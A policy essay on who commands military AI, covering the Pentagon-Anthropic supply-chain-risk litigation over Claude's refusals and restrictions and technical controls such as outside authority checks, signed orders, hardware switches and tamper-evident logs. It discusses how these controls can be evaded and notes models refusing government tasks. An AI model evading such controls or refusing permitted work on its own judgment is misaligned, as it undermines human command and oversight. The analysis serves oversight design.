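The hardest problem is deciding whether an order is lawful. An order to arrest legislators before a vote is fairly easy to judge, but the lawfulness of an order to bomb an ammunition depot beside a canteen depends on how many people are in the canteen, what the depot contains and how much the attack would help. A robot would get most of these facts from the army that wants the attack, so a false report could mislead it as easily as it could mislead a pilot.

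Someone must also decide which interpretation of the law the robot follows. An executive order that President Trump signed in February 2025 forbids executive-branch employees from presenting a legal view as the position of the United States if it contradicts his or the attorney general's. If military AI followed the same rule, a president could get it to accept an order by obtaining a favourable legal opinion. If it followed its developer's interpretation instead, the company's lawyers would gain power over military operations. Courts are more independent than the president or the developer, but they usually rule months or years after an attack.

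Mistaken refusals matter too. Suppose an army gives its machines 10,000 orders a month, of which ten are unlawful. A system that catches nine of the ten but wrongly refuses 1 percent of lawful orders will block about a hundred lawful ones. In combat, some of those refusals would get soldiers killed. A system that refuses only blatantly unlawful orders might catch four of the ten and block one lawful order. Commanders could probably accept that, and the system would still refuse orders to attack a parliament or shoot prisoners. It would stop few disproportionate air strikes, so commanders and their lawyers would still have to judge whether a strike was proportionate.

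Forethought observes that developers now design military AI simply to follow instructions and leave legal compliance to the operators. It also warns that people may not trust a machine that refuses an order its commander insists is lawful. They have some reason not to, since a fault or false information from an enemy could cause the same refusal.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

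A company that supplies an AI model can limit what armed forces do with it, through the contract or by training the model to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, went to court over such limits in 2026.

The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises a court filing in which Anthropic says the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. According to the filing, the Pentagon insisted that September that the model be available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's stated reason for keeping those bans, as the judge summarised it in the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, is that Claude is not ready to be used safely for either purpose.

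The Pentagon holds that a supplier should not decide which lawful military tasks its product will perform. Michael called Anthropic's products a risk because "they don't want to do the things that we need them to do". He told CNBC in November, as Freedom Bunker reported, that the company's terms of service prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. In his view, if contractors cannot use a model for such work, their reliance on it endangers the department's supply chain. These limits are much wider than the two that Anthropic says it kept. Michael may have been describing the company's general terms instead of its final offer, but his remarks do not make clear which he meant.

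On 27 February 2026, after talks broke down, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. American forces still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by demanding up to six more months of service from a supplier it called dangerous.

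Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down the designation made under one of the laws. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called the evidence for the government's actions "slim" and held that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for its public criticism.

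On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant. The majority upheld the designation because the company built restrictions into Claude and might redesign it to block work that the Pentagon thought the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

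The two rulings can stand together because they apply different laws, so the Pentagon may still remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The appeals ruling does not ban Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court does not seem to have announced a decision by early December.

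How much power Anthropic had over the Pentagon's systems is disputed. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate its government version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on Anthropic having trained the model and being able, in theory, to send updates. It also cited occasions when Claude had supposedly refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems. On this record, the fear that the company would switch Claude off during a battle looks weak, and the fear that a model might unexpectedly refuse a task looks better supported.

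### Should a supplier have a veto?

A company that refuses to sell its product for autonomous weapons does not bypass the chain of command, because it neither uses force nor orders anyone else to. It withholds its help, as a pilot might by refusing to fly a mission. Its engineers may also know better than commanders where the model fails. If machines replace many of the soldiers who could refuse an order, suppliers will be among the few outsiders still able to object.

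But nobody elected the company, and it has less claim to a place in the chain of command than Milley had. An executive could be mistaken about a war or have business interests in it. In September 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to switch on Starlink, his company's satellite internet service, near Crimea so that it could guide sea drones against Russian warships. Musk refused, saying he did not want the company to be complicit in a major act of war. Whether or not he judged the danger correctly, his decision limited what Ukraine's military could attack. A supplier's refusal is also easy to get around if another firm sells something similar. The Pentagon turned to other vendors after the talks with Anthropic failed, much as the Chinese army found another commander for Xu's troops.

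NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, tells agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company therefore cannot withdraw a deployed model on its own, even over safety concerns. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions of up to a year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

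The rule has a good purpose. Soldiers should not lose a system they rely on in combat because an executive has changed his mind, and Forethought's scenario of hidden loyalties warns of a company that could secretly alter military AI. The rule does not force a company to sell. The Council on Foreign Relations treats the clause as addressing who controls a deployed system, which it considers a separate question from what the system may lawfully do.

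The rule applies less clearly to a model whose developer trained it to refuse certain orders. If the government knew about the refusals when it accepted the model, the company has not changed anything without approval. But an official could argue that a model that refuses an order has in effect blocked its own use. The memorandum also requires AI that the government can steer. A law-following model might then be acceptable only if the government decided what counted as lawful.

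The clause also restrains only one of the people in Forethought's scenarios, a company's chief executive who would tamper with an army's machines. It does not restrain a head of state who would have them retrained to obey him personally, because the memorandum requires the "Federal Government" to know of and approve a company's changes without specifying which officials must agree. A president's own staff could approve the changes without telling the commanders who depend on the system.

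## Safeguards that military AI would need

The White House memorandum requires AI that people can control and steer, but its public text does not explain how a weapon would tell a valid order from an invalid one. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli makes a similar criticism of Directive 3000.09, writing that it demands human judgment but provides no mechanism to guarantee it before a machine acts. He wants engineers to build weapons that cannot act without the commander's permission.

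Most of the parts for such a system exist, and some are decades old. Each protects against some failures and does nothing about others.

### A check outside the model

The AI agent that destroyed a bridge when told to stop vehicles from crossing it had misjudged its goal. Its developers could train it to respect limits, but the restraint would then be part of the same software that made the mistake. Oktenli would give the decision to a separate program, small and ordinary, between the agent and the weapon. The agent would have to submit the weapon, the target's position and the type of target, and the program would pass the command on only if these matched the order in force. If the order covered vehicles and the agent submitted a bridge, the program would block the attack. The program handles only numbers and codes, so an enemy couldn't mislead it with a persuasive sentence, the way attackers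 have misled language models.

A safeguard that checks attacks against a commander's limits depends on the information it receives. It can check the weapon's position and the time with its own instruments, and it can count attacks. But it usually can't tell whether a target labelled as a vehicle really is one, because the label comes from the recognition software. A commander should therefore limit the place, time and number of attacks even when she mainly cares about what the weapon hits.

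A program that checks one action at a time would also miss harm that builds up over many permitted steps. Sahoo proposes an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score between 0 and 1 for how hard it would be to undo, and the agent must stop and ask a person once its total reaches a limit set by the commander. In his invented scenario, eight drones have a limit of 5 points each, but the group's limit is 25, well below the combined 40. Such a budget might have stopped the agent that alarmed a neighbouring country with ten small steps, but only if someone had scored the steps high enough. An engineer might give a very low score to moving a launcher out of its garage because it is easy to drive back, even though nobody can undo the neighbour's reaction.

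Oktenli would also give the machine less freedom when the stakes are higher. An agent could move or collect sensor data by itself, but it would need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian buildings. Before a serious action, it would wait a limited time for approval and abort if none came. Under the usual human-on-the-loop arrangement, by contrast, the machine goes ahead unless someone objects.

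The Pentagon already has a way to describe how much an outside check adds. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, sorts software into five control categories:

| Category | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can step in in time | AI that sets off a warhead by itself |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to step in | The same AI with an outside check that can block it |
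| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent protections | AI that needs an operator's approval and a separate firing circuit |
| 4. Influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but no accident follows if he does nothing | A map of recent sightings |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no effect on safety | Payroll software |

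Engineers decide how thoroughly to examine software based on its category and the worst accident it could contribute to. If that accident could kill someone, software in categories 1 and 2 gets the most thorough examination, including an analysis of its code, and category 3 software gets a slightly less thorough one. Developers therefore still have to examine the AI closely even if they add one outside check.

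An engineer can read all the code of a neural network and still not know what it will do, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers learned in training. She can, however, analyse a few thousand lines of ordinary code that check whether a position is inside a rectangle. This is a strong practical argument for keeping the authority check small and separate from the neural network.

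The standard deals with accidents, so it doesn't cover a colonel who deliberately turns working drones on his government. Its categories also depend on whether someone can really intervene. An officer who has to approve a target every 20 seconds may not be an independent protection, even if the design documents list the officer as one.

### What a signed order contains

The commander who sent six loitering munitions over the valley wants to do so again, with tighter limits. She permits four attacks on armoured vehicles inside the same four-by-ten-kilometre rectangle, between 6:00 and 6:30 pm. The checking program in each munition compares every proposed attack with her order.

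| Part of the order | What the program compares it with | How the comparison can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer: the brigade commander | Her digital signature | An enemy has stolen her signing device |
| Area: the rectangle | The munition's position | An enemy fakes the satellite navigation signal |
| Targets: armoured vehicles | The label from the recognition software | The software mistakes a tractor for a tank |
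| Number: four attacks | The attacks made so far | The munitions have lost contact with one another |
| Time: 6:00 to 6:30 | The munition's clock | Someone sets the clock back |

A digital signature uses a pair of numbers called keys. The commander's signing device holds the private key, which is secret, and combines it with the text of the order to produce the signature. Each munition holds the matching public key, which it can use to check a signature but not to produce one. If an enemy changes 6:30 to 7:30 in the order, the signature no longer matches the text and the munition rejects the order. If the enemy records the order and sends it again the next day, the munition rejects it because it has expired.

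The munition also has to verify that this commander may give it orders. Her general can sign a certificate stating that the key is hers and that she may permit attacks only in the border district. The general's own certificate is signed by someone above him, and so on up to a root key that technicians load into the munition before the army receives it. The signatures then follow the chain of command, including the limits on each officer's authority. The mutinous colonel's perfectly steerable drones would reject his order to attack the capital because his certificate didn't cover it.

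The limit of four attacks is hard to enforce if the six munitions share it, because each would need to receive reports of the others' attacks, and jamming could block those reports. The commander can avoid this problem by giving four munitions permission for one attack each before launch. The other two may only search until she signs a new order for them. Sahoo's group limit has the same problem. Eight drones that lose contact with one another could each use 5 points, for a total of 40, so each would need a limit of about 3 points to keep the total below 25.

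The time limit is the easiest to enforce. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by well under a second in half an hour, and the munition can read it without a radio signal. The clock should not accept satellite corrections during flight, since an enemy could send false ones to extend the permission.

None of this helps if the agent can bypass the checking program and set off the warhead. Military aircraft have long kept the release consent signal on a separate wire for a similar reason. In a munition, the current that fires the warhead could pass through a switch that only the checking program's chip can close. Oktenli recommends anchoring the check in hardware that the AI system doesn't control. The two chips should also get their software from different sources, or one bad update could defeat both.

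A hardware switch protects well against software faults and remote hackers, but much less against a mechanic with a soldering iron, who can bypass it by joining the wires on either side. Burying the switch deep inside the weapon, as designers did with later permissive action links, would be expensive in a drone that an army buys by the thousand.

### Thirty minutes over the valley

The munitions launch at 6:00. At 6:11 one of them detects what its software labels a tank. The checking program confirms that the munition and the target are inside the rectangle, that the order is valid and that this munition hasn't used its attack. The program then closes the switch, and the munition dives.

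At 6:20 the enemy starts to jam the radio link. The commander can no longer see what the munitions are doing or call them back. Her order is valid until 6:30, so the three remaining munitions with permission to attack may still do so. If a dive takes 20 seconds, none may start one after 6:29:40. At 6:30 they must abort, even if a column of tanks has just come into view. They fly to an empty field that she chose before the launch, and disarm.

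Stopping also carries some risk, because it leaves several unexploded weapons in the field and a munition that has gone off course may land elsewhere.

The enemy is probably jamming satellite navigation too. Without it, the munition must estimate its position from its own movements or from camera images, and the error grows. If the error reaches 300 metres, the program should ignore targets within 300 metres of the rectangle's edges to keep attacks inside it. This shrinks the usable area from 40 square kilometres to about 32. If the munition can no longer estimate its position at all, it must stop attacking at once, even if the order has time left.

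Oktenli's second article for the Modern War Institute, published in August, is about what happens when the signals come back. Suppose the navigation signal looks normal again for two seconds at 6:24. If the program restores full permission immediately, an enemy who sends short bursts of interference can switch the munition between attacking and waiting, and may be able to choose when it attacks. Such bursts can also be cheaper than constant jamming and harder to trace. Engineers avoid a similar problem in heating systems by having the thermostat turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that it doesn't keep switching at 20.

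Oktenli's rule is to withdraw permission immediately and restore it slowly. Depending on the mission, the program might wait until the data has been good for some time, a second kind of sensor agrees, or an operator sends new instructions. He also wants each permission tied to the evidence that justified it. If the munition loses the tank behind a barn and picks up another vehicle on the far side, it has to start the check again.

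Deciding how long the commander's permission should last is a small-scale version of the always/never problem. Suppose the tanks are equally likely to arrive at any moment between 6:00 and 7:00, and the jamming continues from 6:20 onward. In each minute after 6:20, there is a 1 percent chance of an event that would make her cancel the attack if she could, such as a ceasefire or a friendly patrol entering the valley.

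| Permission ends at | Chance that the tanks arrive while it is valid | Chance that she would have cancelled it before it ended, but could not |
|---|---|---|
| 6:20 | 33 percent | none |
| 6:30 | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| 6:45 | 75 percent | 22 percent |
| 7:00 | certain | 33 percent |

The right row depends on the battle. If the inhabitants left weeks ago and the tanks would otherwise overrun her brigade, she might choose an hour. If diplomats are about to announce a ceasefire, even ten minutes without contact could be too long.

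While the link works, she doesn't have to choose. She can give a ten-minute permission and renew it every five minutes, so that it never outlasts contact by more than ten minutes. Sahoo similarly proposes that an agent that misses a scheduled check-in may take only actions it can reverse until contact returns. In his scenario the drones check in every 15 minutes, so the munitions would miss the 6:30 check-in and lose their permission at the same time as under her order.

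### Recall and the second signature

Until 6:20 the commander could also have recalled the munitions. A recall can stop an attack that was validly ordered but has since become a mistake. Unlike a nuclear missile, a loitering munition can turn away until the last seconds of its dive.

The recall also needs a signature, or an enemy could recall every munition with a forged message. But an army can let more people recall a weapon than order an attack, since a mistaken recall usually does less harm than a mistaken attack. The captain whose patrol has strayed into the valley could have a device that stops the brigade's munitions, even though he has no authority over them. However, each extra device is another that an enemy could capture and use to disarm the munitions at will.

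For large attacks, an army could require two signatures. One officer might be allowed to release up to 20 munitions alone, while a larger number would need a second officer with his own device. This would stop a single rogue officer, or a thief with one stolen device, from launching hundreds. An officer could try to get around the limit by signing ten orders for 20 munitions each, so the launchers would have to keep a running total of what each officer had released. A second signature adds little if both officers have read the same false report. It also takes time, so the rule makes more sense for planned attacks than for defence.

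### Records, tests and incident reports

After the strike on the school at Minab, outsiders could not establish what the approving commander had seen or how long he had looked at it. A good record would answer both questions. In *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford University policy memo, Solomon proposes that an officer ranked lieutenant colonel or higher approve a language model's output for crisis planning before anyone uses it. A log would keep the prompt, the output and a short justification, and the forces would have to store records for at least five years.

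A record is worth little if the people it incriminates can change it. Engineers can make changes visible by including in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, which is a short number computed from that entry's text. If someone alters entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. He could hide the change by recomputing the fingerprints in every later entry, so the army should regularly send the latest fingerprint to someone he doesn't control, such as a court or an inspector. Solomon would give the central log to an oversight committee under the Department of Defense, which would be a problem if the department itself were under suspicion.

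Loitering munitions destroy their own records when they explode. They can transmit what they saw just before the dive, but jamming may block the transmission. In the example, investigators would have the signed order and a full account of the attack at 6:11, but the crater might be their only evidence of an attack at 6:27.

Testing is meant to find failures before a system is used in the field. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) write in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that AI can quickly lose accuracy in conditions outside its training data, even when a human would consider the difference irrelevant. They add that repeated tuning can make this worse. If developers train a weapon on many landscapes but test and adjust it only in temperate Europe, it may become more accurate there and less accurate in the tropics,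 and nobody will notice the decline until the weapon is used in the tropics.

Oktenli proposes that testers attack the permission system as well as the recognition software. They would jam, deceive and interrupt a munition's sensors and plot what it was permitted to do at each moment. He notes that a Pentagon manual on testing, DoDM 5000.101, already calls for testing under electronic attack and degraded conditions but does not require testers to measure how permissions change over time.

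Sahoo suggests testing whether a weapon follows its operator's corrections. It would pass only if a large correction produced at least 90 percent of the change the operator wanted, and a moderate one at least 60 percent. The drone in his scenario that moved only 40 percent of its sensor time away from a false target would have failed. During a mission, the system would also send small, harmless corrections that looked like ordinary commands, to check that the drones still complied. Sahoo illustrated these proposed thresholds with an invented mission, so it is unclear how well they would work.

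Rare failures are hard to rule out by testing. A team that runs 3,000 realistic trials without a failure can be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the team would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. Simulations can run that many trials, but they cover only the conditions that somebody thought to simulate.

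Incident reports can catch some of the problems that the tests miss. On 24 March 2003, between the two Patriot shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. Nine days later, Patriots shot down the Hornet. A near miss like this can warn an armed force of a problem without anyone being killed, but the report has to reach other units quickly, and people have to be willing to make it. Officers would be less willing if they expected a reprimand. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations they report within ten days.

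### What carries over from nuclear weapons

The most useful idea from nuclear weapons control is that the people or machines holding a weapon should lack something they need to use it until a valid order arrives. A signed order can serve this purpose for a drone, roughly as the code for a permissive action link does for a bomb, and it can also set limits on place, time and number.

Nuclear weapons and many conventional fuses already stay inert until they detect the expected flight, and engineers could extend this principle to drones at little cost. If a munition arms only after a real launch and some minutes of flight, a software error can't make it explode in its crate.

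Guarding the weapons is much harder to copy, because conventional forces have far more of them. A single Pentagon award to the start-up Vector covers 5,000 drones, according to Defense Daily, and the army had delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects", another kind of small drone, to 14 formations by late November. Armies will not put two guards beside each drone, but they can apply the two-person rule at the far fewer places where soldiers load orders into launchers.

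Voting is also hard to carry over from nuclear launch to autonomous weapons. Different people vote in each Minuteman launch centre, but six munitions that run the same recognition software on similar pictures of a tractor will tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement is little evidence that they are right. It would be better to compare a camera with a heat sensor that runs separately developed software, much as satellites and ground radar are used to check each other's missile warnings.

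The largest difference between safeguards for drones and those for nuclear weapons comes from communications links that an enemy may disrupt. A munition already in the air can't wait indefinitely for permission, and it may be out of contact during the minutes that matter most, so it has to carry its authorization on board. That authorization needs an expiry time. Nuclear weapons mostly do without one, because a missile that never receives its code stays in its silo and is still available the next day.

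A government can tolerate more failures with cheap weapons. If one in five munitions aborts without attacking, the army can compensate by buying a quarter more of them, but a nuclear planner could hardly accept that failure rate.

### Speed, keys, jamming and bad orders

The authority check adds little delay, although opponents of such controls argue that they would slow down weapons that have to be fast. A munition can verify the signature before launch, and comparing a proposed attack with the order takes a small fraction of a second. Oktenli rejects slowing machines to human speed, since an enemy would not do the same.

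*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks a person. Operational commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that must respond immediately would be exempt. A five-second minimum would prevent purely automatic approval but leave almost no time for checking. Israeli officers reportedly spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, which was widely criticised as far too little.

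A second worry is that an army that gives keys to thousands of weapons will lose some of them. If the weapons carry only public keys, an enemy who takes apart a captured drone can't use what he finds to sign orders. The army then mainly has to protect the commanders' signing devices, of which there are far fewer.

An army will still lose some of the devices its commanders use to sign orders. If an enemy captures one, headquarters can broadcast a warning telling drones to reject its signature, but a jammed drone won't receive it. Certificates that last only a day would limit the damage, because the enemy could use the device only until its certificate expired, and only within the limits of that commander's authority. But a brigade out of contact with its headquarters for more than a day could no longer give its own drones a valid order.

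An enemy could also exploit the rule that weapons must stop when authority is missing, by jamming them constantly to disarm them. Oktenli replies that giving a weapon full permission to attack wouldn't defeat the jamming and would only let it attack on bad information. He proposes deciding in advance what a jammed weapon may still do, such as track a target, relay data or move to another area. Under his proposal, some weapons could also keep attacking certain targets if several of their own sensors gave matching readings.

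This is a sound answer for a munition near civilians, but less so for the commander in the valley, because a weapon that only tracks the tanks does not stop them. A better option is for her soldiers to load a new signed order into a second group of munitions by cable and launch them at 6:30. Jamming over the valley can't interfere with the cable. She uses twice as many munitions to cover the hour, but no group flies on a permission older than 30 minutes. If the weapons are cheap, using the extra munitions may be reasonable.

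The hardest objection to answer is that a bad order can look lawful. A signature shows who gave an order, and its limits show what that person permitted, but neither shows that the order was right. The attack that hit the school at Minab would have passed the authority check, because a commander approved it and the missiles presumably hit the coordinates they were given. Checking the target against a no-strike list would have helped only if someone had put the school on the list.

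The checks also can't stop whoever controls the root key. A president who wanted to use drones against the legislature could order technicians to issue a certificate that covers the capital. The state could split control of the root key among five office-holders and require at least three of them to agree before changing what certificates may permit. It would then be hard to find office-holders whom the president can't dismiss. A robot built to refuse unlawful orders might be another obstacle, but only as long as nobody retrained it.

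### The Senate's draft rules

Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026, ahead of work on the annual defence bill, according to Just Security. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the draft's rules on AI weapons largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. They also take substantial portions from Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. The committee wants the Pentagon to control autonomy, but also urges it to "maximize uses" of the technology.

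Compared with the safeguards above, the draft, as the Association describes it, looks like this:

| Safeguard | The Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|
| Authority check outside the model | Not mentioned |
| Signed orders with limits | Not mentioned, though systems must comply with the rules of engagement |
| Separate hardware consent | Not mentioned |
| Stopping when authority is missing | Partly: fail-safes must let people take manual control |
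| Two people for large releases | Not mentioned |
| Recall | Operators must be able to intervene or terminate |
| Records | Systems must keep target selection data and logic |
| Realistic testing | Required, including against enemies who adapt |
| Incident reporting | A repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |

The draft bill would be an improvement because it would put into law parts of a directive that the Pentagon can now rewrite, and it explains "appropriate levels of human judgment" more fully. Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would essentially ban both lethal force without such judgment and the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. It would also forbid AI from deciding whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A separate bill by Senator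 Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned AI from nuclear targeting as well, but the committee left out that provision.

Testing may be the weakest safeguard in practice. The draft relies on the Pentagon's test director to confirm that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for that office by two-thirds. The previous year's defence act already ordered a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but a framework is of little use without people to carry out the tests.

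*RAIDA One Pager* (2026), from the Office of Senator Chris Coons, describes stronger language on recall in the Coons-Reed bill. Operators would have to be able to monitor any AI system in use, notice unintended behaviour and switch the system off by hand. But according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), oversight and a manual override would be required only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". That would be a mistake, because a reliable system can still act without authority. A drone that hits its target every time still needs a way to receive news of a ceasefire, and if a mutineer controlled it, its reliability would make it more dangerous.

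A stricter bill in the House, by Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs, would exempt missile defence and require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for other intentionally lethal uses. The "or" may mean that a human only has to watch. For five years, commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The rule is sensible, but it might not have saved the school at Minab, because the outdated label came from a database that people had compiled.

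It is not yet known whether the Senate committee's rules will become law. On 14 July the Senate failed to open debate on its bill, because the vote was 50 to 46 and it needed 60 votes. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed its own version eight days later, with a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House version also requires updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. Incident reporting seems the part most likely to become law, because both chambers' texts contain some form of it.

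In early December, leaders of the two armed services committees were still settling the final text. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that they might release it within days and that it would include measures on chip exports. Her article did not mention the rules on AI weapons.

Even if all the rules survive, they do not specify how a weapon would verify that the person commanding it is entitled to do so. Congress may reasonably leave signatures and switches to the Pentagon's engineers, as it does with most technical standards, but who controls the root key is a political question that the draft does not answer. If a president's own staff held the key, drones would accept his order to use them against people in the United States, even though he would be breaking the new law.
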